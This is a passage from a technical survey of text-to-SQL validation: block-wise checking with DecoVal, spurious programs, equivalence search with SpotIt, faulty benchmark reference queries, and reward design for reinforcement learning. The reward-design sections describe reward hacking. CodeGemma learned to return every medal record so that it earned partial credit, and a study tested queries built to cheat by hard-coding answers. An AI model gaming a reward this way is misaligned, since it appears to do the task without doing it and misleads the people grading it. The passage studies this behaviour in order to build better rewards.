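| Round-trip, blocks | 153 | 26 |
| Synthetic execution, whole query | 188 | 33 |
| Synthetic execution, blocks | 220 | 46 |

Round-trip critique benefited most from splitting queries into blocks. A short block is easier to translate accurately than a long query, which loses details when translated into a single question. Of the 200 wrong queries that the critique missed, 89 got the top similarity score.

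Synthetic execution rejected more than half of the correct queries even without splitting, probably because it is hard to invent a consistent database and work out the right answer for a complicated question. When it checked queries block by block, it caught over 90% of the wrong ones but accepted only 15 of the 62 correct ones. Splitting lowered the average of its recall and specificity from 60.5% to 57.4%.

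### The cost of more blocks

A correct query passes only if the validator approves every block. If each check wrongly rejects 4% of good blocks, independently of the others, a correct query with eight blocks passes with probability

0.96⁸ ≈ 0.72.

More than a quarter of correct queries would fail, even though each check passes 96% of good blocks. With four blocks, about 85% of correct queries would pass. That is close to the 85.5% specificity GPT-5.6 Sol achieved with DecoVal's default settings, which produced four blocks per query on average.

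Zhang and colleagues also halved all the limits to split queries more finely, which raised the average to 7.9 blocks. Compared with judging whole queries, the three models they tested gained 27 to 35 points of recall and lost 29 to 35 points of specificity. GPT-5.6 Sol's specificity fell to about 60% or less, well below the 72% in the calculation. Each smaller block must have been more likely to be wrongly rejected, perhaps because it made less sense by itself or because the model that wrote the requirements made more mistakes.

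Some of the gain in recall may also be accidental. A validator that rejects 4% of good blocks at random will reject about 28% of eight-block queries, including wrong ones in which it failed to detect the real error. The tests with models count every rejection of a wrong query as a success, even if the block the validator rejected was a good one.

For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average of recall and specificity changed by less than three points across all block sizes. Splitting queries made these models stricter but not much better at telling wrong queries from correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol improved most at the default block size, where its average was 5.8 points higher than for whole queries. The detailed results above come from GPT-5.6 Sol, so they show DecoVal's most favourable case.

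It's also unclear how much the careful choice of blocks contributes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dividing the query into blocks mattered much more than finding the best ones. Zhang and colleagues tried cutting each query at random permitted places into as many blocks as DecoVal used. Recall was 39.1% and specificity 83.9%, so the model caught two fewer wrong queries and lost one more correct query than with DecoVal's blocks. Cutting wherever the original query already had a named or nested part gave a recall of 42.0% but a specificity of only 74.2%.

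The scoring formula may underestimate the risk of false rejections. When a block is within all limits and has a perfect meaning score, the formula gives it a 100% chance of being judged correctly, so only μ penalizes adding another block. A false rejection rate of 4% would correspond to a μ of about 0.04, forty times the default.

Extra blocks also take people more time to check. The students took just under four minutes per block, so eight blocks would take about half an hour. In ordinary use, people could stop at the first block they rejected.

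### Errors between blocks

Some errors are easier to see in the whole query. One of the BEAVER queries used a left join, which keeps rows from the first table even if they have no match in the second and fills the gaps with `NULL`. The calculations that followed correctly skipped those missing values, but a later grouping step turned each unmatched row into an extra row of the result. DecoVal had put the join and the grouping in separate blocks. Each block had correct requirements and looked right, so the validator accepted the query. When given the whole query, the validator rejected it.

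The hockey tables can produce a similar error. Suppose a user asks how many games each channel showed:

```
Block 1    List every game with its channel, if it has one.
           SELECT games.date, channel FROM games
           LEFT JOIN broadcasts ON games.date = broadcasts.date

Block 2    Count the games for each channel.
           SELECT channel, COUNT(channel) FROM block1
           GROUP BY channel

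Result     Local 3, National 1, NULL 0
```

No channel showed the games of 2 and 9 February, so block 1 lists them with a `NULL`, which is right for a list of every game. Block 2 counts correctly, but it also groups the games with no channel, so the result contains a channel that doesn't exist. Somebody who sees both pieces of SQL can notice that the left join was the wrong choice, but checking block 2 alone means remembering that its input contains games without a channel and working out what `GROUP BY` does with them.

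This is consistent with the proof that a wrong query always has a faulty block, because a validator can still overlook that block. Strictly speaking, block 2 is faulty here, because it returns a row that isn't a channel when its input is exactly as described.

The whole-query check caught 13 wrong queries that the block check missed, so requiring a query to pass both raised the number of wrong queries rejected from 97 to 110. Combining the block check with round-trip critique of the whole query instead worked about equally well, with 111 rejections. Either combination wrongly rejected only one or two more correct queries than the block check alone, a much smaller increase than finer splitting caused. More than half of the 243 wrong queries still passed.

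## Why a matching answer does not show that the steps are right

Suppose a user asks whether Minnesota played at home at least as often as away. Minnesota played three home games and two away games, so the right answer is yes. Queries that match the name exactly miss one of the home games and count two of each, but they still return yes. If Minnesota then played a sixth game, away to Chicago, the same queries would count two home games and three away games and return no. The right answer would still be yes, because the correct counts would be three and three.

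The first answer was right and came from the queries, but one of them was wrong. The final answer alone does not reveal this error, and text-to-SQL benchmarks and training methods commonly compare only final results.

### Spurious programs

Researchers in semantic parsing met this problem earlier, when they trained systems on answers alone. They call a logical form, or any other program, spurious if it returns the right answer for the wrong reason. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, give an example about an athlete's results:

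| Venue | Year | Event | Finish | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2001 | 400 metres | 2nd | 47.12 |
| Finland | 2003 | 400 metres | 1st | 46.69 |
| Germany | 2005 | 400 metres | 11th | 46.62 |
| Thailand | 2007 | Relay | 1st | 182.05 |
| China | 2008 | Relay | 7th | 180.32 |

The question is where the last first-place finish occurred, and the answer is Thailand. A correct program picks the later of the two first-place rows and returns its venue. Other programs return Thailand through wrong steps. One picks the first-place row with the longest time, which works only because the later win was in a relay. Another subtracts 1 from the year in the last row and returns the venue for 2007. For the average training question in WikiTableQuestions, the search found about 25,000 programs that returned the right answer.

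To distinguish correct programs from spurious ones, Pasupat and Liang made 30 altered versions of each table by drawing new values for each column from the old ones. In one version, the last first-place finish is in China but the longest first-place time is in Germany, so the program that selects the longest time returns the wrong venue. They then picked the five versions that would best separate the programs and had people answer the question again on each.

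For about a fifth of the questions, the new answers ruled out the correct programs too. Some workers made mistakes or read the question differently, and some tables made no sense, for example listing a person's date of death before their date of birth. For the other questions, the answers ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs.

### Searching for a database on which two queries differ

Execution match has the same weakness, because it compares a query with the reference query on a single database. One BIRD question is about districts where the average income is above 8,000 but no more than 9,000. A model's query used `> 8000`, while the reference query used `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which includes 8,000. The lowest average income in the benchmark's database is 8,110, so both queries return the same result.

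Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, describe a tool that searches for a database on which two such queries differ. It treats the cells of a small database as unknowns, as in algebra, and writes down what each query would return in terms of them. It then adds the condition that the results differ. A solver, a program that looks for values that meet a set of logical conditions, does the rest. For two ways of counting Minnesota's home games, the problem would look like this:

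```
Unknown:      h, the home team in a table with one row
Query 1:      returns 1 if h = 'Minnesota', otherwise 0
Query 2:      returns 1 if h begins with 'Minnesota', otherwise 0
Condition:    the two results differ
Solution:     h = 'Minnesota Wild'
```

The solver could also have returned "Minnesotaxyz". If the queries give the same result on every database with one row per table, SpotIt tries two rows per table, and so on up to five. When it finds a database where the results differ, it runs both queries on it to confirm the difference. A query passes if the search finds no such database, even if time ran out or SpotIt can't translate some of the SQL. Two queries that agree on every database with five rows per table could still differ on a larger one.

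A difference may appear only with data that would never occur, such as a negative age. SpotIt+, a later version by Tremante, He and colleagues (2026), infers rules from the benchmark's database, such as the range of a number column or the fixed set of values in a text column, and requires the invented data to follow them. But a rule can hold in that database by chance. Incomes there run from 8,110 to 12,541, and a rule that enforced this range would hide the difference at 8,000. SpotIt+ therefore uses a language model to select the rules that are likely to hold in general and to widen ranges that are too narrow.

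Both teams tested the same ten systems on BIRD's development questions. In the original test, SpotIt lowered the scores by 9.8 to 13.5 points. The table shows four of the systems in the later test, with the percentage of queries that passed and each system's rank among the ten.

| System | Execution match | SpotIt | SpotIt+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3 (1st) | 60.1 (3rd) | 63.4 (2nd) |
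| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5 (2nd) | 60.9 (1st) | 63.6 (1st) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4 (3rd) | 56.9 (6th) | 60.6 (5th) |
| CHESS | 63.6 (9th) | 53.9 (9th) | 56.5 (9th) |

Across all ten, SpotIt+ lowered scores by 6.1 to 8.8 points compared with execution match. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) found similar drops with a different method. It used a language model to generate a test database from the question and the schema, and required a query to return the same result as the reference query on both the original database and the generated one. This lowered the scores of five systems on BIRD by 5.5 to 9.1 points.

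The lower scores count some correct queries as wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 queries from CSC-SQL that had passed execution match and then failed SpotIt. The model's query was at fault in only 26% of them. In 10%, the question had more than one reading, and in more than half, the reference query was wrong. If this sample is typical, the model's mistakes explain only about three points of CSC-SQL's original 12.5-point drop. The income question is one of the cases with a faulty reference. The model's query was right, because "exceeds 8,000" rules out 8,000.

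### How often the reference query is wrong

Jin, Zhu and colleagues audited two benchmarks, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow. For each question, an AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model ran test queries on the database and wrote a report on possible errors. Two people independently checked every question the agent had flagged, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. The team then looked for the same kinds of error in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included errors from an earlier audit.

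They found errors in 263 of 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). The table gives the share of faulty questions with each type of error. Some questions had more than one.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | `BETWEEN` includes the limits, but the question excludes them | 29% | 49% |
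| The query misreads the data or schema | An event has several budget rows, and the query doesn't add them up | 58% | 58% |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | "Grades 1 through 12" includes kindergarten | 11% | 12% |
| The question is ambiguous | Two tables have a column for the diagnosis | 30% | 24% |

People did not review every question the agent had passed, so the audit may have missed some errors. But it also counted a question as faulty even if the error did not change the result on the benchmark's database. The Spider team updated its reference queries in October 2025, after the audit.

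If the reference query is wrong, a correct answer can be marked wrong, and a wrong answer can be marked correct. Suppose the reference query for counting Minnesota's home games used `home = 'Minnesota'`. It would return 2, missing the game listed under "Minnesota Wild". A model that wrote the same query would pass, while a model that also included "Minnesota Wild" would return the correct count of 3 and fail.

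To measure the effect, Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 systems on both versions. For six questions they also changed the data. One of these asked for the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, and the original query sorted lap times as text. They added an 11-minute lap, which as text sorts before any time that begins with "2", so that a query with this fault would no longer return the right driver.

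On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of a system's failures into passes and 8.0 of its passes into failures. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. On 12 questions, it went from fail to pass after a correction to the reference query alone. On five of those, the annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a count, and CHESS had included it. Another system, SFT CodeS, had also left it out on two of those five, so it lost two passes.

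The largest moves were nine places in either direction, and the rankings before and after correction were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings). With 100 questions, each answer is worth one point, so small changes in rank mean little, but a rise of 19 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Training on matching results

Models also learn mistakes from wrong reference queries. Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency*, checked 500 training examples each from the Spider and BIRD benchmarks and found errors in 36.6% and 54.4% of them, respectively. One Spider question asks for the name of each aircraft and the number of flights it completed. The reference query uses an ordinary join, which drops any aircraft with no flights. More than 150 Spider training examples contain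 this mistake. Three leading systems that relied on the data made the same mistake on all ten similar questions in a test, and got them right after the researchers fixed the examples and retrained the systems.

In reinforcement learning, the model doesn't have to copy a reference query. It writes several queries for a question, and a program runs them and gives each one a score, or reward. Training then makes queries with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each query with the others written for the same question:

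A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the query's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A determines how strongly training favours the query. Suppose a model writes four queries to find out whether Minnesota played at home at least as often as away. The first handles both spellings, the second uses exact matches, and both return yes. The other two fail to run. If a matching result earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, μ and σ are both 0.5. The first two queries each get A = +1, so training favours the faulty query as much as the correct one.

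In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report an average false-positive rate of 32.8% for such rewards. They corrected a sample of about 2,500 BIRD training examples, 61% of which had errors. A model trained on the corrected examples was 11–16% more accurate than one trained on BIRD's original training set. Adding a check that each query was equivalent to the reference query and a reward for using the background information supplied with the question helped another model score 93.0% on a corrected set of BIRD questions. That is about the human score on BIRD, but people were tested on a different set of questions.

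### CodeGemma and partial credit

Early in training, few queries return exactly the right answer, so some researchers give partial credit. Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, trained two models on questions about athletes' medals. A query scored -100 points if it failed to run and 1 point if it ran, plus up to 100 for overlap with the right answer and another 1,000 for an exact match.

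One of the models, CodeGemma, learned to exploit the partial credit. Asked in which city Shevon Jemie Lai had won the most medals, it wrote a query that returned every column of all the athlete's medal records. The right city, Kuala Lumpur, was somewhere in the output, and the query earned 101 points. The model could use the same query for other athletes by changing the name.

A reward of 101 points was enough, even though an exact answer would have earned 1,101, because the model wrote only two queries per question. When their rewards differ, the formula always gives the better query the same positive A and the other the same negative A, however large the difference. A query with 101 points is therefore reinforced over one with 1 point as strongly as an exact answer would be. The bonus of 1,000 matters only if the model writes an exact answer in the same pair as the query that returns everything.

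CodeGemma's share of exact answers barely changed (from 49.5% to 49.7%), while the share of its queries that caused an error fell from 11.1% to 4.5%. The other model, SQLCoder, didn't exploit the partial credit, and its share of exact answers rose from 31.5% to 49.8%.

### Grading on databases the model never sees

A wrong query can return the right answer on one database, so an obvious remedy is to grade it on more. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) tested this with artificial shop databases. One question was how many different customers had bought a grocery product in 2025, but the model's query counted orders instead. Each buyer in the original database had placed one order, so both counts were 10. In a second database, the right answer was 12, but the query returned 15.

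Their method runs the model's final query on the original database and usually two altered copies that the model can't see. Some alterations change the right answer, for instance by adding customers. Others leave it unchanged but add rows that make a faulty query return the wrong answer, such as a payment split into two instalments, which an incorrect join would count twice. In the strict version, a query gets the reward only if it matches the reference query on every database.

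Before training, they tested the reward on 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 queries with realistic bugs, and 2,839 queries built to cheat. The cheating queries contained the answer as a fixed value, returned no rows, or selected rows by ID.

| | Original database only | With hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy queries that got the full reward | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Cheating queries that got the full reward | 54.1% | 1.9% |
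| Correct queries rejected | 0% | 0% |

A buggy query still passes if neither copy contains rows that expose its bug. Testing on a single larger database, with as many customers as the original and two copies together, caught more bugs, and only 7.8% of buggy queries passed. But every query that contained the answer as a fixed value received the full reward, because the model can look up the answer in any database it has access to.

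Training with hidden copies did not clearly improve the models. Rai and colleagues trained a small model (3.35 billion parameters) three times with each reward, using a milder version of the hidden-copy reward that gives partial reward for matching some of the copies. On new questions, 8.4% of the queries from models trained with hidden copies were right on all five test databases, compared with 11.7% for models trained on one database. The difference varied from −7.2 to +1.2 points between runs, so it could easily be chance. On Spider, the models trained with hidden copies did 1.6 points better, which could also be chance.

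This is probably because the two rewards disagreed on only 5–7% of the queries the models wrote, so there was little to learn from the difference. In a separate experiment on 36 questions where lucky matches were common, the share of queries that passed on the original database but failed on a copy rose from 59% to 73% under the single-database reward and stayed at 53% under the strict reward. Each reward was tested in only one run, and the strict reward didn't produce a more accurate model there either. The hidden copies are clearly better at detecting cheating, but the study gives no good evidence that training with them produces better queries. The result might differ for a stronger model or one that had more chances to cheat.

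### Errors that leave the result unchanged

Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, try to work out in general which errors a reward can remove. They define a reward's sensitivity to a type of error as the difference between the average reward of queries with the error and that of queries without it:

sensitivity = | E[R | error] − E[R | no error] |

R is the reward and E means the average. If the sensitivity is zero, queries with the error earn the same average reward as those without it, so training has no systematic tendency to remove it. The proof is sound, but as Nair and colleagues acknowledge, such an error can still become rarer if it tends to occur in queries that also have other errors that lower the reward. Their evidence about training comes from simulations with two made-up error types, not from a language model. In the simulation where join errors never changed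 the result, 20% of queries still had one after 2,000 training steps, while errors in conditions fell from 30% to 0.4%.

For text-to-SQL, we can safely conclude only that a reward based on results alone can't favour one of two queries that return the same result on every database used in training. This isn't always a problem, because many of the errors in the analysis are redundant steps that only make a query slower. In one example, a query meant to count enrolled female students unnecessarily joins the table of students to enrolments and courses. The count is right if every student has exactly one enrolment, but it would be wrong on a hidden database in which a female student had two.

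### Scoring the steps as well

A program that also compared intermediate results would catch the mistake about Minnesota's home and away games. The home count should be three, but the exact-match query returns two, so that step would fail the check even though the final answer is right. The away count would match the expected two, but only because no row lists "Minnesota Wild" as the visitor. Intermediate results can therefore also match by luck, and running each step on several databases would make that less likely.

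A harder problem is that most questions have many correct decompositions. A system could count Minnesota's home games (3) and all of its games (5), then check that the first number is at least half the second. Both steps are correct, but a program that checks for 3 and 2 would mark the second one wrong. In their study of spurious programs, Pasupat and Liang found about 3,000 equivalent correct programs for the average question. DecoVal's validators avoid relying on a single expected path by checking each step against its own sub-question, but the reward then depends on validators that make mistakes.

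Fixed rules can check some properties of a step without specifying which steps the model must take. Nair and colleagues suggest a reward based on the share of a query's conditions that match at least one row. This would catch a search for "California" in a column that contains "CA". It would miss the error in `home = 'Minnesota'`, which matches two rows, and it would penalise a correct query about a team that Minnesota never played.

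Scoring steps also brings back partial credit. In tests by Rai and colleagues, buggy queries received an average reward of about 0.65 out of 1 with partial credit, compared with 0.30 when only a matching final result counted. A model could learn to collect points for easy steps without answering the question, much as CodeGemma did. Nair and colleagues propose giving at least half of the total reward for the final result, so that a query with a wrong result cannot score higher than one with a right result.
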